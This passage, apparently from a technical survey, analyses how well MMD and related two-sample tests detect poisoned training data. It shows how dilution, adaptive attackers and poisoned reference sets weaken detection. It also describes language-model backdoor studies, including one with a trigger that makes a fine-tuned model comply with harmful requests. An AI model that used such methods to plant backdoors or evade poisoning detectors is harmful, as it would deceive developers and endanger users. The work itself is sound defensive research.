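Class sizes also affect detection. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had the attacker label the poison as the remaining large class. Activation clustering found 56.1% of the BadNets poison when that class was twice as big as the others, and none when it was 200 times as big. Many real datasets have uneven class sizes, so results from balanced benchmarks may be too optimistic.

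### The problem of using a poisoned model

Most of these methods train a model on data the defender does not trust, and Dey and Islam object to this. The objection is serious for flipped labels, because a network that has memorized a picture of a dog as "cat" may represent it much like a real cat, which hides the wrong label.

For triggers, the fitting can help detection. Lin and colleagues' detector, RPP, adds random noise to each training image and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. A trigger holds the prediction steady, so a small change is suspicious. They tested RPP on BadNets poison after 20, 50 and 100 rounds of training on balanced CIFAR-10. As the backdoor's success rate rose from 83% to 99%, the share of poison found rose from 88% to 98.5%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 9.8% to 4.5%.

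This may be acceptable if the defender throws the first model away. But if that model fails to learn the backdoor, the method may pass data that would compromise a larger model or one trained for longer.

The model has trained on the suspect data but usually not on the clean reference set, and networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. The features of the two sets could therefore differ even if every image is clean. The samples would then not be exchangeable, and a permutation test on those features could have a false-alarm rate above α.

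RPP may illustrate the problem. Lin and colleagues set its threshold with 100 clean images, which should keep the false-alarm rate at or below about 6%. The rate stayed within that limit on other clean images they had set aside, but reached 19.6% on the poisoned training sets. To avoid this, a defender could split the suspect data, train the model on one part and compare the other part with the reference set.

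The features can also come from a model that has never trained on the suspect data. Han and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-100 and used it to compare CIFAR-10 images with 20 verified clean images and two verified poisoned ones. After the data was cleaned this way, clean-label attacks without triggers succeeded at most 5% of the time, but clean-label backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. The difference may arise because a network that has never trained on a trigger has not learned to amplify it. The method also needs known examples of the poison, which most defenders do not have.

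Aseervatham and colleagues take the opposite approach and train a deliberately simple network, so that it learns the trigger easily but the real classes badly. They assume that, in each class, the 20 images the network classifies most confidently are probably poisoned and those it classifies least confidently are probably clean. They find the pixel that most influences the network's decisions on the probably poisoned images, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a two-sample test for single numbers, to check whether that pixel is equally important in both groups. They consider the class suspect if the p-value is below 0.01.

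This needs no clean reference set, but it is circular in another way, because the network's own confidence defines the two groups and they could differ in a clean class too. The researchers therefore add a check that does not depend on the p-value. They extract the suspected trigger, paste it onto images of other classes, and keep it only if the network then assigns enough of those images to the suspect class. The check works for a small, fixed pattern, the kind of trigger their method assumes.

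## How much poison a test can detect

In Yang and colleagues' tests, SCAn usually failed when the poison share was only 1% or 2%. A small share also makes poison harder to detect with MMD and energy distance. Both compare averages over whole sets, so each clean sample in a suspect batch moves the batch's average closer to the reference average.

### How clean samples dilute the distance

Let P be the distribution of clean data and A the distribution of malicious data. If a share η of the suspect batch is malicious, the batch follows the mixture

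Q = (1 − η)P + ηA

A mean embedding is an average, so the embedding of the mixture is the same weighted average of the two embeddings: μQ = (1 − η)μP + ημA. Subtracting this from μP leaves η(μP − μA), and therefore

MMD(P, Q) = η · MMD(P, A)

*An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses this identity to study classifiers trained on contaminated data. The identity holds for any kernel and any kind of malicious data, with or without labels. Squared MMD is therefore proportional to η², and so is squared energy distance, because it is twice a squared MMD. A batch that is 10% malicious gives 1% of the squared distance of a wholly malicious batch, and a batch that is 1% malicious gives 0.01%.

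The squared energy distance between {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} is 56/9. Suppose the reference is {0, 1, 2} and the suspect batch combines both sets into {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6}, so η is ½. The average distance is 22/9 between the batch and the reference, 8/9 within the reference, and 22/9 within the batch. The squared energy distance is therefore 44/9 − 8/9 − 22/9 = 14/9, a quarter of 56/9.

### How much data is enough

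The distance that chance produces between two clean sets does not depend on η. It shrinks only as the sets grow, so a tester can make up for a small poison share only with more data. *USAD* gives a condition under which a test will probably raise an alarm:

N η² Δ² ≳ log(1/α) + log(1/β)

Here Δ is the MMD between clean and malicious data, β is the miss rate (1 minus the power), and the logarithms are natural. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". N is the effective sample size for n reference samples and m suspect ones:

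N = nm / (n + m)

If the two sets are the same size, N is half the size of each. If one set is much smaller than the other, N is slightly less than the size of the smaller one.

The condition compares the true distance, ηΔ, with the chance distance, which is proportional to 1/√N. Because the poison share η is squared, halving it quadruples the data the tester needs. Stricter error rates require much less extra data. Cutting both α and β from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the right-hand side from 6.0 to 9.2, so the tester needs about 50% more data.

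*USAD* states the condition informally and for its own two statistics, one of which is an MMD between covariance matrices. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) proves a matching result for the ordinary MMD test with a bounded kernel, if the two sets are similar in size. It also proves that no test can do better by more than a constant factor against every difference with a given MMD. A test designed for one kind of poison could still do better against that kind.

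The proof requires at least (6/α) log(2/β) reshuffles, which is 443 when α and β are both 0.05. This number does not grow with the data. The number of blocks that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' faster permutation test needs to detect equally small distances does not grow with the data either.

The constant factor can make a large difference. In the earlier example where two distributions differed in one of 3,072 coordinates, squared MMD was about 0.0001. With the constant set to 1, the condition would require two sets of about 120,000 samples. A few hundred in each set are enough because all pairs of samples are almost equally similar, so the estimate of squared MMD varies little by chance. But the constant does not depend on η or N, so the trade-off between poison share and sample size remains the same.

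### Thresholds for some typical sets

Suppose Δ is 0.5, α and β are both 0.05, and the constant is 1. For one-dimensional data and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 when two bell curves lie about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The condition then becomes Nη² ≥ 24. This table shows the smallest share that meets it, as an order of magnitude:

| Clean reference | Suspect batch | N | Smallest detectable share | Malicious samples |
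|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 16% | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 999 | 15% | 155,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 9,900 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 0.69% | 6,900 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 50 million | 0.069% | 69,000 |

The first row shows the firm with 1,000 trusted images and 10,000 purchased ones. The smallest share of poison the firm can detect stays at about 15% however many more images it buys, because N can never exceed the number of trusted images. To detect a 1% share, the firm would need more than 240,000 trusted images.

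A better kernel or better features can raise Δ, and doubling Δ helps as much as doubling the poison share. But the MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed √2. Even if the poison differed from clean images by that much, the smallest share the firm could detect would be about 6%.

The last row is also impractical to compute in full, because two sets of 100 million samples form about 20 quadrillion pairs. Estimators that skip most of the pairs have less power.

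### When the number of poisoned samples is fixed

The last two rows of the table show that a hundredfold increase in data cuts the smallest detectable share to a tenth, but multiplies the number of malicious samples by ten. Suppose both sets contain m samples, and k of the suspect ones are malicious. Then η is k/m and N is m/2, so Nη² = k²/(2m). With the same settings as before, the test needs

k ≥ 6.9 √m

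Larger datasets make detection easier if the attacker poisons a fixed percentage of the data, so that k grows in proportion to m, but harder if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples.

*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* shows that, with a Gaussian kernel and two sets of m samples, replacing one sample changes the measured MMD by at most √2/m, whatever the replacement. In a set of a million, 250 replacements can change it by at most 0.00035, while two clean sets of that size typically differ by about 0.0009 by chance with the median bandwidth. Some testers want this insensitivity, and *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) presents kernel tests designed to tolerate corrupted samples.

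In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the success of an attack on a language model's pretraining depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the text. Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or fragments of words). A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

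The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were equally long, the standard training set for the smallest model would contain about 7 million documents, and that for the largest about 155 million. This table compares what the attacker needed with what an MMD test would need, if the defender had an equally large clean reference set:

| Model size | Documents | Poison the attacker needed | Poison the test would need | A 0.1% share |
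|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 7 million | 250 | 18,500 | 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 155 million | 250 | 86,000 | 155,000 |

Under the older assumption that poison makes up 0.1% of the data, the test would miss it in the smaller set but detect it in the larger one. With 250 poisoned documents, the test would miss the poison in both sets, by a wider margin in the larger one. By the same calculation, the test could detect 250 poisoned documents only in a set of about 1,300 documents or fewer.

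Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, while the poisoned examples taught it to comply if a request contained the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. An MMD test would need about 2,200 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 to detect the poisoning.

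A neural network can learn from examples that are too rare to change an average noticeably, so poison this diluted can still plant a backdoor in a language model. It is harmless to a classifier studied by Van Rooyen and colleagues, which assigns each input to the class whose examples are more similar to it on average. They prove that contamination leaves this classifier's error rate unchanged if the shift in its mean embedding is smaller than the margin by which it classifies clean data.

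The figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers usually add, and they note that more complex behaviours may need more poison. But MMD would still detect the poison as datasets grow only if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grew at least as fast as the square root of the dataset's size. A defender could probably find the documents used for this backdoor more easily by scoring each one separately, since hundreds of random tokens are conspicuous in a single document.

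### Power in diluted batches of adversarial examples

*USAD* has the most detailed measurements of how dilution affects these tests, but they concern adversarial examples given to a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, not poisoned training data.

In the first experiment, each batch contained 50 images, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. SAMMD's power was 0.828 when the whole batch was adversarial, 0.344 when 60% was, and 0.052 when 20% was. At the same shares, MMD-DUAL's power was 1.000, 0.806 and 0.068. USAD still detected every batch when 60% of the images were adversarial, but its power fell to 0.350 at 20%.

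The second experiment used smaller shares and a stronger attack, with a limit of 8/255. The clean reference set always contained 100 images. This table shows how often each test raised an alarm at α = 0.05:

| Adversarial share | USAD, batch of 50 | USAD, batch of 1,000 | MMD-DUAL, batch of 50 | MMD-DUAL, batch of 1,000 | SAMMD, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.961 | 0.189 | 0.578 | 0.056 |
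| 5% | 0.150 | 0.396 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.033 |

At a 10% share and a batch of 1,000, USAD detected almost every batch and MMD-DUAL more than half. SAMMD did no better than its false-alarm rate, even though each batch contained 100 adversarial images. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE also stayed near 5%. At a 1% share, every test was close to its false-alarm rate. (The researchers rounded the number of adversarial images down, so a batch of 50 with a 1% share contained none.)

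Small differences in the table mean little. *USAD* reports 500 tests for each result, but all the MMD-DUAL and SAMMD results are multiples of 1/90, so they may come from far fewer tests.

Larger batches helped little at low poison shares because the reference set was small. Going from 50 to 1,000 suspect images raises N only from 33 to 91. At a 1% share, matching the Nη² at which USAD reached a power of 0.961 would take two sets of about 18,000 images each.

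These results also show that the thresholds are rough. With N at 91, a 10% share and the constant set to 1, Δ² would have to be 6.6 for a power of 0.95, but a squared Gaussian MMD cannot exceed 2. The MMD tests' weak results are consistent with this, but USAD's results are not.

Dilution also affects a difference in spread in another way, which may be part of the explanation. USAD's variance discrepancy is zero for {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}, but a batch that mixes the two is more spread out than either. With the kernel used earlier, an even mixture has a variance discrepancy of 0.06. If the malicious samples form a tighter cluster than the clean ones, the cluster lowers the batch's spread while mixing raises it, and the two effects can cancel. Backdoored images that a network represents almost identically might form such a cluster.

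### Evidence from poisoned training data

Researchers seem to have published little direct evidence on how the power of these tests falls as the poisoned share of a training set shrinks. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) proposed the right comparison, between a safe part of the training data and newly arrived data. But they tested it only on simulated single numbers, comparing 50 values from a bell curve with 50 poisoned values, all equal to either q or −q. The test detected the poison with high probability after they transformed the data with secret random polynomials, a precaution against attackers who know the test. Every value in the poisoned sets was malicious, so the experiment did not measure how well the test detects poison mixed with clean data.

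Their paper illustrates what happens when Δ is zero. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. Without the secret transformation, the test gave a p-value of 0.99 when comparing a million values from a bell curve centered on 0 with a million poisoned values that were all 15 or −15. Half of the poisoned values lay above the clean ones and half below, so the sets did not differ by this measure, and no amount of data would help. MMD with a characteristic kernel can detect this kind of difference.

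The distances that Xia and colleagues measured in VGG-11 can be used to estimate roughly how much real backdoor poison a test can detect. By the mixture identity, diluting their patch-triggered images to 6% of a batch would reduce the squared MMD from 2.88 to about 0.01, no larger than the value for two clean sets. With sets of 500 images, the test would therefore probably become unreliable around that share. This estimate favours the defender because it assumes that the network has already learned the backdoor.

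*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* comes closest to an MMD test of backdoored classes. It tests its method on CIFAR-10, road signs, faces and 100 classes of ImageNet, against an attack that gives each image a different trigger. With 30 clean images per class, the infected class stood out clearly on all four datasets, and as few as eight were enough to identify it. But the attack used a lot of poison. It poisoned each image with a probability of 10% and gave all the poisoned images the same label. If it drew them evenly from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, more than half of the training images with that label were poisoned.

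The method also avoids much of the dilution by dividing each class into normal and suspicious samples before it computes MMD, which makes the division the difficult step. If the division were perfect, η would be 1, and with Δ at 0.5, about 24 poisoned samples would meet the condition however large the dataset was.

### Testing by supplier or by class

A defender can also raise η by dividing the data before the test, using a criterion that the poison does not determine. Suppose the firm's 10,000 purchased images come from 20 suppliers, 500 from each, and one supplier provided all 300 malicious images. In a single test of the whole purchase, η is 3% and Nη² is 0.8, far below the 24 needed when Δ is 0.5. Testing that supplier's images separately raises η to 60%. The batch is smaller, but the firm can still compare it with all 1,000 trusted images, so N falls only from 909 to 333 and Nη² rises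 to 120, almost 150 times as high.

Dividing α by 20 to allow for the 20 tests raises the required value of Nη² from 24 to 36. The test of the dishonest supplier still easily exceeds this. The firm would also need more reshuffles for each supplier, about 8,900 by the formula above.

Testing each class separately works in a similar way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls the share of poison within one class the class poisoning ratio. In the earlier example of 500 triggered CIFAR-10 images, all with the same label, this ratio is about 9% in the attacked class, compared with 1% overall. With a clean reference set of 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, Nη² is 2.5 for the whole set and about nine times as large, 22, for the attacked class.

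The gain is smaller than in the supplier example because the reference set has to be divided too. Testing ten classes also requires a stricter α, which reduces the gain to about six times. With Δ at 0.5, the test would need an Nη² of 33, which is still more than it would have. But clean images within one class vary less, so a kernel tuned to that class may give a larger Δ.

Dividing the data helps only if the poison is concentrated. If each of ten classes contains the same share of poison, η stays the same in every test while N falls to a tenth, so each test is weaker than a single test of the whole set. A defender who does not know how the poison is distributed could test both the whole set and each class, and lower α to allow for the extra tests.

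Text for pretraining has no class labels, but a defender can divide it by source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. If the poisoned shares of documents are similar to these shares of tokens, and Δ is again 0.5, detecting the poison in a random sample of Dolma would take two sets of about 6.6 million documents each. Testing Wikipedia alone would take two sets of about 11,000 articles each, if the defender had that many clean Wikipedia articles for comparison.

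## Whether the tests hold against an attacker who knows them

An MMD test responds to the product ηΔ, the poison share times the MMD between malicious and clean data. An attacker can lower η by mixing in clean samples. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can also lower Δ by preparing malicious samples that the test measures as closer to clean ones. Halving both η and Δ cuts the product to a quarter, so the defender needs about 16 times as much data. But malicious samples that pass the test may do less harm, the attacker may need more of them, or the attack may require control over more than the data.

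### Adversarial examples prepared to pass

Gao and colleagues tried to defeat their own test, SAMMD, with adversarial examples given to a trained classifier. Their ordinary adversarial examples fooled the classifier every time. The rate fell to 89.08% for images optimized only to pass the test, and to 61.34% for images optimized both to pass the test and to fool the classifier. SAMMD still detected both optimized sets. Gao and colleagues concluded that attacking the test makes adversarial data less able to mislead a classifier.

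The order of the two percentages is surprising, because adding misclassification to the attacker's goals should have raised the rate. The combined attack may have been poorly optimized, and a better one might require the attacker to sacrifice less. The attack also targeted a version of SAMMD with a fixed kernel, whereas the actual test tunes its kernel on part of the suspect batch after the attacker has submitted it. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore target only the fixed version. This gives the defender a real advantage, but an attacker who knows the tuning procedure could try to predict its result.

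*USAD* describes a similar experiment, also with adversarial examples. The attacker knew the test and could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. This table compares the power of the test against an ordinary attack and an adaptive one, with a separate adaptive attack against the statistic in each row:

| Statistic | 10 images, ordinary | 10 images, adaptive | 30 images, adaptive | 50 images, adaptive |
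|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy only | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise only | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Variance discrepancy, which compares how widely the features spread, was the best single measure against ordinary attacks but the easiest to evade. The response to noise was harder to hide, though with 50 images it did only about as well against the adaptive attack as it had with 20 to 30 against the ordinary one. USAD, which combines the two measures, kept more power than either alone, probably because the attacker had to suppress both signals with the same small change to each image.

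An attacker has to trade off evading the test against doing harm, and these power figures do not show how much harm the evasive images could still do. The batches also contained only adversarial images, which made them easier to detect.

USAD did much worse against an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. It detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images. A recent detector that scores images one at a time detected none of the adversarial images, so testing whole batches helped. The attack moved the images by an average straight-line distance of only 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 4/255 per value allows a distance of up to 0.87, about 12 times as far.

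A detection rate of 44.8% may still deter someone who has to attack repeatedly, but someone who poisons training data may need only one delivery to get through. If results for different batches were independent, ten malicious batches would all pass only about 0.3% of the time. But ten clean batches would set off at least one alarm 40% of the time at α = 0.05, so the defender could not treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

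### Poison that passed other defences

The evidence on poisoned training data is less favourable to defenders, although most of it concerns filters and feature-based detectors, not two-sample tests.

Xia and colleagues, who had found large distances between the features of clean and backdoored images, also showed that an attacker can shrink those distances. This cut the F1 scores of three feature-based detectors from 90–100% to 60–70%. If half of the test images carry the trigger, a detector that flags every image scores 67%, so the weakened detectors were close to useless. The backdoors remained about as effective as before. However, this attacker controlled the training procedure as well as the data, which a company hired to train a model could do but someone who only sells training images could not.

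Attackers who control only data have also evaded defences. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that by 2018 researchers had designed poison that fooled anomaly detectors. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied models that predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence the victim used. The poison got past the leading defences, some of which left the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence.

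In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) poisoned world models, which agents use to predict the results of their actions. The attacker altered a limited fraction of the fine-tuning data and, in the main experiments, knew the model's design, starting weights and training objective. The agents performed much worse, and the poison evaded filters that look for large prediction errors or for errors that build up over time. The defenders had not adapted these filters to the attack.

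Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also point out that making poisoned points harder to detect reduces the effect of each one, so the attacker needs more of them. They argue that the extra points may be easy to add if the data come from many identical sensors, because one vulnerability would let the attacker compromise them all. Their proposed defence, BayesClean, rejects points based on a model's uncertainty about them. It improves on earlier defences when the poisoned points are both numerous and hard to detect.

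This trade-off matters for MMD because adding poisoned points raises η. If an attacker halves Δ but must double η to do the same damage, ηΔ is unchanged and the test is about as likely to raise an alarm as before. Stealth helps against an MMD test only if Δ falls by a larger factor than η rises. A filter that scores each point separately lacks this protection, because adding more points does not make any one of them look more suspicious.

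### What a pass guarantees

A small MMD limits how much the average of a function can differ between two datasets. For any function f in the kernel's function space, that difference is the inner product of f with μP − μQ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) also applies to mean embeddings, an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. This gives the bound

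|E f(X) − E f(Y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD(P, Q)

where ‖f‖ is the norm of f. For example, the sets {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} have an MMD of 1.00 with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 3. Let f be the kernel's bump centred on 1, which has a norm of 1. Its average is 0.96 over {0, 1, 2} and 0.42 over {4, 5, 6}. The difference is 0.54, within the limit of 1.00.

The bound can also limit the damage to a trained model. Let f be the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is for a given image and label, and suppose the norm of this function is at most B for every model the defender might train. The kernel must then compare labels as well as images. The argument has three steps:

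1. The trained model's average loss on clean data is at most B · MMD higher than its average loss on the suspect data.
2. On the suspect data, its loss is no higher than that of the model that would have been best for clean data, because training chose the model with the lowest loss there.
3. That other model's loss on the suspect data is at most B · MMD higher than its loss on clean data.

Ignoring sampling error, training on the suspect data therefore raises the average loss on clean data by at most 2B · MMD, or 2BηΔ.

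The firm in the earlier example has 1,000 trusted images and 10,000 purchased ones. By the rough condition for sample size, with its constant set to 1, an alarm is 95% likely if ηΔ is at least 0.08. Poison that would usually pass the test could therefore raise the average loss by at most about 0.16B. More data lowers this limit. With a million samples in each set, it is 0.007B.

In practice, B may be huge or infinite. The norm measures how sharply a function varies compared with the kernel. In one dimension, a bell-shaped bump narrower than about 0.7 times the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel has no finite norm. Neither does a function that jumps from 0 to 1, such as one that records whether a classifier gets an image wrong. The guarantee is therefore better suited to averages of smooth functions, such as the average brightness of a set of images within a fixed range, than to the error rate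 of a neural network.

### Why this does not rule out a backdoor

Even when B is small, the bound covers only averages over the clean and suspect data. A backdoor causes harm on triggered inputs, which may never occur in clean data. Two models that agree on every clean image have the same average loss on clean data, even if one misclassifies every image with a white square.

If triggered images make up 0.1% of a training set and the loss for each image lies between 0 and 1, learning the trigger changes the average training loss by at most 0.001. Yet it can change the model's output on every triggered image the model later receives. After training, the attacker decides how often to use the trigger, so the share of poisoned images doesn't limit how many failures occur or how much harm they do.

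The same is true of an attack on one chosen image, such as the feature-collision attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which barely changed overall accuracy. If the image showed the one person an attacker wanted a face-recognition system to misidentify, the average would barely reflect the harm. A small MMD is therefore much better evidence against poison that lowers overall accuracy than against backdoors or targeted attacks.

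### The link between distance and error

Zhang and colleagues argue more directly that evasion reduces harm. They prove that the L1 divergence limits how far a trained two-class classifier's error rate on adversarial examples can exceed its clean error rate. To evade a detector based on the distance between distributions, they argue, an attacker has to reduce that distance, which lowers the limit on the error rate. They suggest that this explains why such detectors work against adaptive attacks.

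The argument is unconvincing because the detector measures MMD rather than L1 divergence. If it measured L1 divergence, the bound would hold whatever the attacker did, but MMD can be close to zero while L1 divergence is at its maximum of 2. For example, suppose clean data consist of the values 0, 1 and 2, each equally likely, and adversarial data consist of 0.01, 1.01 and 2.01, also equally likely. The two distributions share no values, so their L1 divergence is 2, and the theorem allows the error rate to rise from 0% to 100%. Yet with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 3, their MMD is at most 0.0033.

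More generally, if an attack moves every sample by at most a distance δ, the MMD of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ is at most δ/σ. Replacing δ with the average distance moved gives a similar limit. In Carlini and Wagner's original attack on CIFAR-10, that average was 0.169. With a bandwidth of 15, a plausible distance between two unrelated photographs, MMD could not exceed about 0.011. The attack could therefore mislead the classifier without much effect on an MMD test on raw pixels.

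Taking features from the classifier narrows this gap, because an attack that changes the classifier's output must also change those features. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw the attack weaken. But they observed this only for particular attacks on one classifier, and the theorem does not imply it.

The theorem also does not carry over directly to poisoning, because it covers changes to the inputs of a fixed classifier, and poisoning changes the classifier itself. For a backdoor, the relevant distance would be between clean inputs and the triggered inputs that the attacker sends later. That distance can be large even if the poisoned and clean training sets are almost identical.

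### Certified limits on harm

A defender can also limit the harm from poison without detecting it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who delete outliers and then train a classifier on the remaining data. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned points amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data. For any model θ, the worst-case average loss is approximately at most

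clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point the filter allows)

The researchers look for the model that makes this limit as low as possible. If a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.3 on any allowed point, then adding 30% poison can raise the worst-case loss to at most about 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.11. This holds even if every poisoned point passes the filter, because the filter limits how much damage each point can do. The bound resembles the one from MMD, which also multiplies the amount of poison by a measure of how unusual it is.

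The researchers applied this to support vector machines. They first assumed that the filter knew the true centre of each class and removed points too far from it:

- On MNIST-1-7, which contains only handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, they added 30% poison, for a poison share of 23%. None of their attacks raised the error rate above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%.
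- On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, adding only 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The many irrelevant features in the text gave the attacker more room to do damage without creating outliers.

A real defender has to estimate the class centres. When the researchers estimated them from the poisoned data, they could still certify MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish for up to 5% added poison. With 30% added poison, the attacker could shift the filter and raise the error rate on MNIST-1-7 to 40%, above the 7% limit for a filter that used the true centres.

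These certificates are stronger than a passed MMD test because they cover every attack of the specified kind and measure the harm as a loss or an error rate. But they rely on the approximations that the classifier performs about as well on new data as on its training data and that deleting outliers changes the clean data little. They also limit only average loss on clean inputs, so they do not rule out backdoors or targeted attacks either.

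Later researchers extended certification to neural networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides worst-case guarantees against an attacker who knows the model's design, its starting weights, the data and the training settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) points out that earlier methods for neural networks are incomplete, meaning they may fail to certify a safe model. It presents the first general method for ordinary training that is both complete and sound, where a sound method never certifies an unsafe model.

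In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who changes only training labels to change the classification of one chosen input. They proved that calculating how much of this poisoning a dataset can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead of an exact answer.

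A certificate limits the harm from a given amount of poison, but a defender cannot rely on an MMD test alone to limit that amount. Passing the test limits ηΔ rather than η, so a large number of poisoned samples could pass if each differs only slightly from clean data. The defender still needs some other reason to believe that η is small.

### When more data does not help

If poison matches clean data in everything the kernel measures, MMD is zero and the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, however many samples the defender has. *USAD* acknowledges that its own statistics have the same limit.

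Suppose each sample has two coordinates but the test uses only the first. The clean set is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the poisoned set is (0, 5), (1, 5) and (2, 5). The test compares {0, 1, 2} with {0, 1, 2} and finds no difference. Adding more samples with the same pattern would not change the result. A test on a network's features has this weakness whenever the network represents clean and poisoned images alike.

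With a characteristic kernel on the complete data, including labels, the population MMD between two different distributions is always greater than zero. An attacker can still evade the test by keeping ηΔ small compared with the chance variation at the sample size available to the defender.

This limit applies to a particular test, and another test might still find the poison. If no clean image contains a certain trigger, a defender who knew the trigger could detect it from a single image, even where an MMD test would need thousands. But the defender has to guess which difference to look for.

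Defenders can make it harder for an attacker to match clean data by choosing the test's features at random and keeping the choice secret, as Cheng and colleagues did with their polynomials. Steinhardt and colleagues note that security experts consider it poor practice to rely on an attacker's ignorance of the system. A random choice is safer than a secret method because the defender can publish the method and draw new features for every test. An attacker would then have to match clean data on all the features the defender might draw. But new features help only if the poison shifts their values enough to detect in the available sample.

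## Where the clean reference comes from and what else raises an alarm

A two-sample test assumes that the reference set is clean and that other clean data would match it. A poisoned reference can hide poison in the training data, and if both contain the same poison in the same proportion, even an attacker who knows nothing about the test will pass it. The test can also flag harmless data if the reference is clean but unrepresentative.

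### When the reference is poisoned too

Suppose a share η₀ of the reference set and a share η of the suspect batch come from the same malicious distribution. Subtracting one set's mean embedding from the other's gives

MMD(reference, batch) = |η − η₀| · Δ

where Δ is again the MMD between clean and malicious data. Take the firm with 1,000 trusted images and 10,000 purchased ones, of which 300 are malicious. If 10 of the trusted images contain the same poison, η₀ is 1% and the distance falls by a third, so the firm needs 2.25 times as much data to detect it. If 30 of them do, both shares are 3%, the distance is zero, and no amount of data helps.

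The same happens if a defender splits one pool of scraped data at random and uses half as the reference. Both halves contain about the same share of poison. They are also exchangeable, so the test raises an alarm with probability at most α, however much poison the pool contains.

A poisoned reference can also make clean data look suspicious. The reference {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6} has a squared energy distance of 14/9 from both {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}. If the low numbers are clean and the high ones malicious, the test gives a wholly clean batch and a wholly malicious one the same score.

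### How impure references affect other defences

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, deliberately put poisoned samples into the reference sets of five defences. The experiments concerned poisoned training data, but none of the defences uses MMD or energy distance. This table shows the results:

| Defence and its purpose | Poisoned samples in the reference | Measure | Clean reference | Poisoned reference |
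|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD (recognizes backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

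A single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector useless. According to the paper's summary, performance deteriorates dramatically when less than 1% of the reference is poisoned, but in this table only I-BAU's reference was less than 1% poisoned. MW-Net still beat the 70% accuracy of training without a defence when a fifth of its reference had wrong labels.

An MMD test should be less fragile than most of these defences, because one poisoned image in a reference of 100 changes the true distance by only 1% of Δ. That change matters little if 30% of the batch is poisoned, but a great deal if only 2% is.

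### Finding a clean subset

A defender without a trusted source has to pick out clean samples from the suspect data. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, professional annotators missed most of the altered images with correct labels. They were better at spotting wrong labels, though they still missed many.

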